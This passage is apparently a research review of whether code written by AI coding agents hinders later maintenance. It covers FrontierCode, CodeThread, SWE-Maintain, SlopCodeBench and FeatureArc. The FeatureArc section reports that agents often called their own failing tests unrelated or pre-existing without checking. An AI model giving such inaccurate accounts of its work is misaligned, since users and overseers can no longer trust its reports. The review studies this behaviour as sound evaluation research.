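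In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the maintainers and Cognition use a reference solution that differs from the pull request the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition attributes this to stricter auditing, which often turned up subtle errors in the original pull requests and, in one case, a security hole. The benchmark's standard may therefore be stricter than the projects' own, which is useful for finding bugs but less useful for predicting what a maintainer would normally accept.

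### Cognition's interests and outside checks

Cognition competes in the market that its benchmark measures. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 and compares it with rivals' scores and prices. Cognition also has ties to other developers on the list. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) is a customer story about Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, who has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin.

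None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and Cognition did publish a table in which its own model fell three places. But outsiders have little evidence for judging the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info" and takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so other researchers can't look for flawed tasks the way OpenAI did in SWE-bench Verified. An auditor with confidential access could still check the benchmark, for instance by having maintainers who didn't write the rubrics review a sample of graded patches without seeing the grades.

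Developers can also optimise for a published standard. FrontierCode's hidden tasks make that harder, but any developer can read which kinds of fault it penalises and train a model to avoid them. SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, but its lead over Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained it, was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. SWE-2's gains from training therefore carried over to the new tasks, which is evidence against narrow fitting to the old ones. Cognition could still have fitted SWE-2 more broadly to its own idea of good code, since both versions reflect that idea.

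### Acceptance as a forecast

METR's baseline shows that a maintainer's verdict is uncertain even for patches the project had already merged. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the results don't show why. Two maintainers might disagree, standards might have risen since the merge, or the reviewer might lack context that an earlier colleague had. A rubric makes the verdict more repeatable, but it still reflects the judgement of the people who wrote it, and another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blockers.

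METR warns that open-source projects' standards could also change as agents write and review more of the code. A maintainer who expects an agent to make the next change might tolerate code that a person would find tedious to read, or might insist more firmly on written reasons. FrontierCode's rubrics will reflect the standards of 2026 until somebody rewrites them.

A maintainer who rejects a patch is predicting that it will cause trouble later. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, for example, if the project later sends warnings to a file, Opus 4.8's version will put the first line of each long warning in the file and leave the rest on the screen. Otherwise, the fault will do no harm. The maintainer who made it a blocker judged the risk worth avoiding. An experienced maintainer's judgement is good evidence, but the benchmark contains no later change that could test it.

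Ordinary project histories can't settle whether a maintainer's forecasts are accurate either. They show how accepted patches turned out, but a rejected patch never enters the project, so nobody finds out what problems it would have caused. Testing the forecasts means building on the rejected patches too, and checking whether later changes to them fail more often than changes to the accepted ones.

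## Comparing next-stage success on different authors' work

The most direct way to test whether a piece of work hinders the next stage is to run that stage on both it and another author's version of the same work. In the `kernS` example, the same coding agent would add the same new kind of input to both patched versions, and the same hidden tests would grade both results, so only the inherited code would differ. If the agent succeeds more often on one author's code over many such tasks, that author's code is the better starting point.

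Two 2026 studies that made this comparison appear to conflict. Patel and colleagues found that agents do worse on agent-written code even when it passes all the existing tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a loss of similar size overall, but no measurable loss when the inherited code passed all earlier tests.

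### Why one sequence of tasks is not enough

A simpler experiment has an agent work through a series of tasks in one project, building each time on its own earlier changes. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Milestone* with 98 tasks from seven open-source projects. Leading models score over 80% on isolated tasks, but the best of them reached only 38% in sequence. This drop doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the agents' earlier code. If an agent fails the third task, that task may be hard, or the agent may have left the code in a bad state after the second. A single run gives only one result per task, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

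The agent's memory is another possible cause. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents solve up to 40 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in one session. The agents kept their conversation and personal files, but the researchers restored the developers' code before every task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within one point of their scores in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost more than five points. In an ordinary sequence, where the code isn't restored between tasks, a loss like DeepSeek's would look like the result of bad code.

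The paired design starts a fresh session for each task and gives every later task two starting points. Let Y_A be 1 if the agent solves a task starting from agent-written code, and 0 if it fails. Let Y_D be the same for the developers' code. The effect of the inherited code is then:

Δ = average of (Y_A − Y_D) over all tasks

A task that the agent solves from both versions, or from neither, adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the agent solves 20 of 200 tasks only from the developers' code and 8 only from the agent-written code. Then Δ = (8 − 20) / 200, a loss of 6 percentage points. Some of these 28 differences will be due to luck, because an agent can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Luck should produce about as many differences in each direction, so the evidence is the imbalance between 20 and 8.

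*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long. Agents attempted each bug once on top of the developers' earlier fixes and once on top of their own. Average success was 58.9% from the developers' fixes and 36.5% from the agents'. Starting from the developers' fixes, GPT-5.5 solved 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, so the later bugs were no harder. Starting from its own fixes, it solved 63%, 41% and 28%. The two rates are close on the first bug, where both conditions start from the same code. The runs from the developers' fixes distinguish a hard task from bad inherited code, although Pan and colleagues describe the benchmark as unable to do this.

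The 22-point gap probably overstates the usual drop in success. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had solved more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' code, which favours the developers' code in the comparison. The tests for a later bug may also cover earlier fixes, so an early missed fix could count against the agent twice.

When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single shared file, the earlier change had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much. In one chain from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. The agent's next fix was correct in itself, but a test failed because the changes to the other three files were missing.

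### CodeThread: rewriting the functions that the next task needs

Patel and colleagues' framework, CodeThread, makes pairs out of ordinary benchmark tasks. The researchers delete the functions a task concerns, and an agent rewrites them from a language model's description of what they should do. The same model then attempts the next task, the benchmark's original issue, on both the human and the agent version of the code.

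An agent's version qualifies only if it passes every test of existing behaviour and fails every test for the original issue. The second condition is needed because an agent that rewrites a buggy function may write it correctly, leaving nothing for the next stage to fix. But this condition also excludes some of the agent's better work, so the comparison may be a little unfair to agents.

The researchers began with 1,377 tasks from 78 projects in ten programming languages. They report results on 704 of these for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5, and 406 were usable for all four models. The table shows how many percentage points a model's success rate changes when it builds on agent code instead of human code. The numbers of tasks and the last row follow from the percentages in the paper.

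| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench, feature requests (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All shared tasks (406) | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The average loss over the four models is about 5.5 points. Three models clearly do worse on agent code, while GPT-5's gains and losses cancel out exactly. The two small benchmarks deserve little weight, because GPT-5's 3.1-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual comes from one task and its 12.5-point loss on FeatBench comes from two. By contrast, GLM 4.7's 13.1-point loss on SWE-Bench Pro comes from 34 tasks. Across models, the average loss is 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising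 code without changing what it does).

### What separated the wins from the losses

Across all the usable tasks, including those that only some models shared, the human and agent versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The model succeeded only on the human version in 64.3% of these cases (about 292) and only on the agent version in the other 35.7% (about 162). This difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

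To find out what the 292 had in common, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data. This method estimates how much each feature of a case multiplies the odds that the human version is the one that works. Eight of the twelve features were standard measures of code length and complexity, four taken before the next task and four after it. Only one of those eight, the number of lines after the next task, showed a clear relation to the outcome. The human version was more likely to be the one that worked when the model had ended up with more code on the agent version. The extra code may be a result of the model's difficulty rather than its cause, since a model that is struggling with a task often writes more.

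The clearest warning sign in the inherited code itself was a change in how a function validates its input or handles errors. Such a change multiplied the odds in favour of the human version by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the human version won 60 of every 100 disagreements without such a change, it would win about 73 with one.

One example comes from a C program that moves data between the machines in a cluster. When the move fails, the human version of `clusterManagerMoveSlot` returns zero, which signals the failure to the calling code. The agent's version checks the error message for certain words and, if it finds them, prints the message and continues. The agent's version passed the existing tests but caused a test for the next task to fail. The fallback in the `kernS` example could do similar harm.

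Error handling accounts for only part of the gap, though, and the whole regression explains little of the variation in which version won. Patel and colleagues also had a language model examine 262 cases where only the human version worked, leaving out those where the two versions differed only in style. The model traced the failing test to a difference between the versions in 54 cases (20.6%). The human version won 130 more cases than the agent version did, so those 54 are less than half of that margin. The error-handling labels seem sound, since a human check confirmed 48 of 50 and a second model's labels gave a similar result.

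A separate experiment supports the finding that tidiness matters little for success. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, prepared six pairs of code repositories that behave the same but differ in how many warnings an automated code checker gives. For three pairs, AI agents made clean code messier by duplicating logic and merging helper functions. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version and was not told which version it was working on. Its pass rate did not differ between versions, but it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on the cleaner code.

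Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the checker they used, so any commercial bias would have favoured finding a difference in success. Their result suggests that the code smells Liu and colleagues counted in AI-authored changes do more to make later work expensive than to make it fail. It also means that scores for erosion and verbosity, which track how code degrades as an agent keeps extending it, can't replace running the next task.

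### SWE-Maintain: three real changes in a row

Pan and colleagues built their pairs from real successive changes. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, and each episode has three changes in historical order. Before accepting an episode, they replayed the developers' own patches and checked that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, except for tests the developers had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code is responsible.

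Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, attempted the episodes with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They made the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from their own, which gave 1,996 pairs.

The agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 points lower when they started from their own code, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 7.2. All ten combinations of system and model did worse. The average drop was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third, when the code contained two earlier agent changes instead of one.

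Both sets of runs start each episode from identical code, so their results on the first change are a check on luck. On that change, the runs that would later continue from the agent's own work did 1.8 points better, so chance doesn't explain the later loss. If an unnoticed difference between the sets caused this lead and persisted, the true loss would be nearer 7 points.

A stricter measure counts a task as solved only if all earlier tests also pass. On this measure, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a loss of 14.0 points. Most of the extra loss comes from *inherited failures*, which are tests of earlier work that already fail in the code a later stage receives. The agent's own code had at least one inherited failure in 1,349 of the 1,996 pairs.

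| State of the agent's starting code | Pairs | Change in success on the new task | Change when earlier tests must pass too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests, and the new task still needs doing | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

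Part of the 21.9-point loss comes from how the stricter measure is defined. An agent that inherits a failure must repair that failure to score at all, although nobody has asked it to and it can't see the failing test. Only 1.9% of these runs ended with every test passing. But the agent also did 7.6 points worse on the measure in the first column, which doesn't count old failures against it.

An early failure can spread to later work, as it did in `python-unidiff`, a library for reading patch files. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a helper function that reads a patch from text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let the library's main class accept text directly. The agent did this correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied the faulty splitting into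 the new function and failed again.

The drop in next-stage success nearly disappears when the agent's code leaves no earlier tests failing. Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code lowers success mainly because it leaves earlier tests failing, and that agent code which passes those tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own.

### Is passing agent code harder to build on?

CodeThread includes only agent code that passes the existing tests, so its 5.5-point loss is best compared with the last row of the table above. The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect the result.

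| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Deleted functions, which an agent rewrites from a description | One or two real changes from the project's history |
| Condition on the agent's code | Must pass the existing tests and fail the next task's tests | None at first; the researchers sort the pairs afterwards |
| Tests that define "passing" | The benchmark's tests of existing behaviour | Hidden tests for the earlier changes in the episode |
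| Projects | 78, in ten languages | 50, all in Python |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Change in success on passing agent code | −5.5 points | −1.1 on the new task; +2.7 with earlier tests included |

The numbers conflict less than the conclusions do. Pan and colleagues say their data exclude a disadvantage of more than half a point, but that is true only of the stricter measure. On the new task alone, a loss of up to 3.8 points remains plausible. The two estimates have opposite signs because agents working on their own code were less likely to break earlier tests while solving the new task. CodeThread's success criterion also requires existing behaviour to survive, so it doesn't exactly match either column.

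Differences in tasks and models could account for much of the remaining difference in results. The median developer patch in SWE-Maintain changes 17 lines in one file. The closest match in CodeThread is probably the bug fixes, where the average loss was 4.1 points. GPT-5 lost nothing in CodeThread, and results varied so much between the four models that two other models could easily give a different average.

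Sorting the pairs by result also leaves Pan and colleagues with easier tasks. Agents starting from the developers' code met the stricter standard in 54% of the 619 pairs without inherited failures, but in only 24% of the pairs with them. This would matter if agent code mainly caused trouble on hard tasks, but in CodeThread, the cases in which only the human version worked tended to be easier ones.

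The position of the agent's code may matter more. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites the functions that the next task concerns, so any oddity in its version is in code the next agent has to work on. In SWE-Maintain, by contrast, 55 of the 200 later changes don't depend on the earlier ones. Among the 619 pairs, however, agents were more likely to succeed only from their own code when their earlier change had already touched functions that the next task needed, so contact with the agent's code isn't harmful in itself. Pan and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because it rests on 53 such successes.

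Untested behaviour could explain both results. An agent's version may differ from the developers' in a way that no current test detects, and this does no harm until a later task relies on the behaviour that differs. This also happened in SWE-Maintain, where Claude Code had to make `parse-crontab`, a library that reads schedules for recurring jobs, work under Python 3. The developers had defined the names missing from Python 3 once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places where the current task used them. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code relied on the shared definitions, and on the third task 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version with errors about undefined names.

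That code passed all earlier tests, so it counts as free of inherited failures by Pan and colleagues' definition. The fault is of the same kind as the one in `clusterManagerMoveSlot`. Perhaps such differences come up more often in CodeThread's tasks because the tasks return to the same functions. Untested behaviour could plausibly explain the gap, but this has not yet been demonstrated, since only 54 failures were traced to a difference between the versions.

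Such a failure is also not always evidence of poor code. In both experiments, the later tasks and most of their tests come from a history in which developers built on the human version, so that version has an advantage. If the original function raises one type of error, a later test may expect exactly that type, and code that raises an equally sensible one will fail. In a live project, this failure matters because other code may rely on the old behaviour. But it is much weaker evidence of how easy the agent's code would be to extend in a new project, where no other code depends on it yet.

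In CodeThread, some of the differences may come from the instructions. The paper's sample description, for a function in the astronomy library `astropy`, requires an error if two inputs have incompatible shapes, but the implementation steps it lists don't include this check. An agent following the description could add the check, which would then count as a change in input validation.

Having a second human programmer rewrite the deleted functions from the same descriptions would help settle this. If later agents also did worse on that programmer's code, the loss would come from departing from the original rather than from AI authorship. Neither experiment includes this control.

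Strong evidence shows that agents do worse on code with inherited failures. Building on agent code that passes its tests could lower success on the next task by anywhere from zero to several points, depending on the model and on how much later work relies on untested behaviour. Requiring earlier tests to keep passing is therefore a sensible minimum for accepting a change, but that requirement did not catch the problem in the `parse-crontab` case.

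### People as receivers

The receiver in all these experiments is another agent, but in practice it is usually a person. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people make 87.7% of the commits that modify agents' code. The first study also found that people and agents change AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. That could mean that the code is stable, that few people use it, or that developers leave it alone because they find it hard to understand.

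Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran the main trial with human receivers, *Echoes of AI*, between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were common. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application that searches for recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each extended one of the resulting programs without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 40 of them to code from the AI group and 35 to code from the group without AI.

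The median time was 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest. The 95% interval for this 37-minute difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code (p = 0.56). The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either. The trial was too small to be conclusive. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

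The times are also rough, because nearly half of all participants took breaks, and for most of those the researchers relied on the participants' own estimates. A more serious weakness for judging a handoff is that the analysis includes only people whose program passed the acceptance tests. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, 150 never submitted a valid program. Many volunteers never start, whatever code they are given, but the results would also leave out anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too confusing.

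The assistants in the trial were mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The developers in the first phase had therefore written their code themselves or supervised it closely. The result is useful as a historical record but provides little evidence about code that an agent writes largely by itself.

*(Im)Paired Programming* is closer to current practice, though its students extended their own code rather than someone else's. The agent group did slightly better at extending the code, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version. This fits with the group's weaker understanding of the code, but the adjusted comparison may be skewed, because a student who wrote an accurate first version without the agent may have been a better programmer than one who reached the same accuracy with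 its help.

No randomised trial seems to have yet given the work of today's agents to developers who have never seen it. Patel and colleagues considered adding human receivers to CodeThread, but decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers.

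## Measuring quality as an agent builds on its own work

The paired experiments stop after one or two inherited changes, but some design decisions create extra work only later. Suppose an agent has to write a command-line program that searches source code. The first specification covers only Python files, so the agent writes the Python-specific rules directly into the search function. The second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. Each time, the agent must rework the same function. If it had given each language its own module, it would only need to add new modules. Both designs would get the same result on a test of the first version, because both find the same text in the same files.

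In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) use this problem to explain what a benchmark needs to reveal the harm from an agent's earlier decisions. The agent has to keep its own code, since swapping in a reference solution after each change would erase the effects of those decisions. It also must not see later requirements, or it could design for them in advance. The specification should describe only the program's external behavior, because a list of required functions would settle much of the design. The tests have to stay hidden because the agent could infer a suitable structure from them.

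SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. Each checkpoint is a new specification that extends the last one. The agent starts every checkpoint in a fresh session, so its only record of earlier work is the files it left behind.

### Strict, isolated and core scores

At each checkpoint, hidden tests cover the new behaviour, and all the tests from earlier checkpoints run again. The benchmark reports three scores:

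| Score | What must pass at a checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Strict | Every test, including those from earlier checkpoints |
| Isolated | Every test for the new specification |
| Core | Only the tests of behaviour that the new specification states or shows |

Under the strict score, one early mistake can make an agent fail every later checkpoint. Suppose an agent mishandles an unusual input at the second of five checkpoints, never fixes the mistake, and gets everything else right. Its strict score is one out of five, because the same test fails at checkpoints two to five. Its isolated score is four out of five, and its core score is five out of five if the unusual input wasn't in the specification. The isolated score can still reflect early mistakes, though, because a new feature that relies on broken code will fail its own tests.

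Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, at 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. Its isolated score was 28.1% and its core score was 66.8%. Every model failed at least one test on every problem. The scores are low partly because the researchers had dropped problems that leading agents could solve in one go.

Between the first and last checkpoints, the average core score fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, while the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times. As with any single sequence of tasks, part of this decline may come from harder specifications rather than the agents' own code.

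### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also score the code itself at every checkpoint. *Erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each `if` or loop. The formula gives every function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

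Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Only B has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 60/85, or 0.71. If the agent adds the next feature to B and B grows to a complexity of 20 and 64 lines, its mass becomes 20 × 8 = 160 and erosion rises to 160/185, or 0.86.

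*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are either duplicates of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once:

verbosity = (lines that match a pattern or duplicate other code) ÷ all lines

A line that both matches a pattern and is a duplicate counts only once toward verbosity. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern, 30 are duplicates, and 10 lines fall in both groups, verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10)/200, or 0.35.

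Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line `main()` function that used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. The function had grown to 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92.

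### The comparison with human projects

To see whether human-written code declines in the same way, Orlanski and colleagues computed both scores for 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each one's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
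| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human code usually gets more verbose too, but much more slowly. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because a step in the agent column is one new specification, while a step in the repository column is the gap between two sampled commits, which could cover a day's work or a year's. A large project also has so many functions that one bad change barely affects its average, whereas a single very long `main()` can greatly affect the average of a new program.

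The difference in level is better evidence. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.33 for erosion, about the same as major frameworks, so popularity and professional polish don't seem to explain the difference. The study didn't give human programmers the same 36 problems one checkpoint at a time, which would have been a fairer comparison.

### Scores of newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists 34 runs on its *SlopCode Bench* page, including runs of several models released since the original study. The table shows some of them.

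| Model and effort setting | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

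The best strict score has risen only from 29 to 32 checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol now has the best isolated score, 32.1%, and Opus 5.5 at medium effort has the best core score, 74.0%. The page has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at its highest listed effort is below the human average of 0.19, though its erosion is well above the human figure. But the page also lists the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern, and that share is above 75% for every model. Verbosity is supposed to include those lines, so it can't be lower than that share. At least one of the two columns must measure something different from its label.

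### Asking for better code

Prompts can make agents' code tidier, but in SlopCodeBench they didn't stop the code from getting worse. Orlanski and colleagues compared a plain prompt, which only told the agent to meet the specification, with two others. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and oversized functions. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

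| Model | Measure | Plain | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Erosion | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| | Strict score | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Erosion | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| | Strict score | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Erosion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| | Strict score | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Both prompts lowered erosion for all three models, but the code still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. A better start still helps, because if GPT-5.5's erosion rose by 1.3 points per checkpoint, it would take more than 20 checkpoints to climb from 0.21 to 0.49, and the longest problem has eight.

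The better prompts cost about 12% more per checkpoint and never improved the strict score. GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, a difference of 11 checkpoints, which a few early mistakes could account for. Its core score changed much less, from 66.8% to 63.3% with the anti-slop prompt and 67.3% with plan-first.

Repeatedly asking an agent to clean up its code may not help much either. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents that were repeatedly asked to refactor made mostly ordinary edits. Depending on the model, only 7.2% to 20.6% of the changes were recognised refactoring steps, such as moving or renaming a function, and agents sometimes undid and redid their own work. A prompt's effect may also depend on the program. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared four sets of instructions on two architectures,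 and the size of the effect varied with the architecture.

Specific feedback during the work lowers erosion far more effectively. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After every turn in which the agent changed code, a program measured the changed functions and sent the agent a list of those with complexity above 6, with general advice on tidying them. A control group got the same advice without the measurements.

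The advice alone reduced final erosion by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. When agents also received the measurements, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. So the decline that Orlanski and colleagues saw is avoidable, at least by their own measure. Chapados and colleagues found no clear effect on correctness. When agents also got a report on untested lines, they passed 1.7 percentage points fewer of the final tests than the control group (95% interval from 3.6 fewer to 0.1 more). Another analysis of the same data suggested a small loss in correctness.

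The agents achieved much of this by splitting functions, which can lower erosion without simplifying the program. In the three-function example, an agent could split B, which has a complexity of 12, into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7. No function would then have a complexity above 10, so erosion would fall from 0.71 to zero, even though the program would still make the same decisions. When Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models.

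The splitting can still be useful. Total branching also fell by 14% to 21% in those three models' code, so the agents did simplify some of it. In a manual check of 20 large reductions, 17 had divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately. But the erosion score doesn't measure whether those parts make the next change easier.

### FeatureArc: errors that nobody reports

SlopCodeBench uses programs invented by its researchers, while *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its 73 tasks from the histories of 53 real projects. Each task follows one feature through 2 to 10 stages, and the developers' own version of a typical stage changed 426 lines of source code. Agents have less freedom over design than in SlopCodeBench because the specifications give the names and signatures that the tests use. Agents also keep the same session throughout, so they can remember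 their earlier work.

Hidden tests check each stage, but the agent never learns the results. If a stage fails, the work stays in place and the agent receives the next specification. This imitates a user who keeps asking for extensions without checking what is already there. After the last stage, another set of tests checks the whole feature.

Across ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% ended with a working feature. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 67.1% and 37.0%.

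Much of this drop occurs because agents must pass several stages in a row. When every earlier stage had passed, agents passed the next one 70.1% of the time. At that rate, a two-stage feature should succeed 0.627 × 0.701 = 44% of the time, which is what Wang and colleagues observed. A five-stage feature should succeed about 15% of the time, but only 1.5% of runs with five or more stages did. Longer features may be harder at every stage, or the final tests may catch more errors.

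When no earlier stage had failed, agents did no worse at later stages than at earlier ones. But they did much worse after a failed stage, passing the tests of new behaviour 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a passed stage. Some tasks are harder throughout, which could explain part of this gap, but when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the rates were still 29.0% and 72.6%. Some of the remaining gap could exist because more capable agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, although each agent's own results also showed a gap.

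In the recorded runs, an error left by an earlier stage caused at least part of the failure in 72.9% of failed later stages. Agents broke something that had worked much less often. Of the runs whose new feature worked at the end, only 3.3% had damaged the project's existing behaviour. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that losses were largest where the inherited code already failed earlier tests.

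In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent gave no sign of having noticed the error. Agents did notice the error in 50 stages, and repaired it in 34 of them. Telling agents about failures might therefore help a lot, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and the errors that agents noticed may also have been the easiest to fix.

The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether the hidden tests would pass. The hidden tests of new behaviour passed 52.7% of the time when the agents' tests passed at the end of a stage, and 45.2% of the time when the agents' tests failed. In 321 of 367 stages with failing tests, the agent called the failure unrelated or said it had existed before, but it had run the same test on its starting code in only 23 of those 321. Even a failure that did exist before may have come from the agent's own work in an earlier stage.

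These findings about causes and awareness depend on labels from three language models. One of them, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested and belongs to Tencent, where most of the researchers work. To check the labels, the first author labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on all 90 judgements about inherited errors and 56 of 60 about awareness.

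### What a score for untidy code establishes

Erosion and verbosity are easy to measure in the same way at every checkpoint. They are good evidence that agents tend to add new logic to functions that are already large. They don't show that this causes problems later, and SlopCodeBench's data suggest that the harm is often small. The table shows how strongly three measures of the code at one checkpoint correlate with results at the next, where 0 means no correlation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

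| Measure | Next checkpoint's pass rate | Next checkpoint's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next change will succeed, and line count predicts the cost of that change much better than erosion does. Patel and colleagues likewise found that standard complexity measures predicted later success poorly. The newer scores fit this pattern, since GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of all 34 runs and the second-best strict score. However, a weak correlation doesn't rule out a real effect. Nearly all the agents' programs were heavily eroded, which leaves little well-structured code for comparison, and eight checkpoints may be too few for bad structure to matter.

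A high verbosity score can also reflect a sensible decision. The `transformers` library, a widely used collection of AI models, scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average. Its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models, which duplicates a lot of code. This may be convenient for a programmer changing one family, but probably not for one fixing the same bug in all of them.

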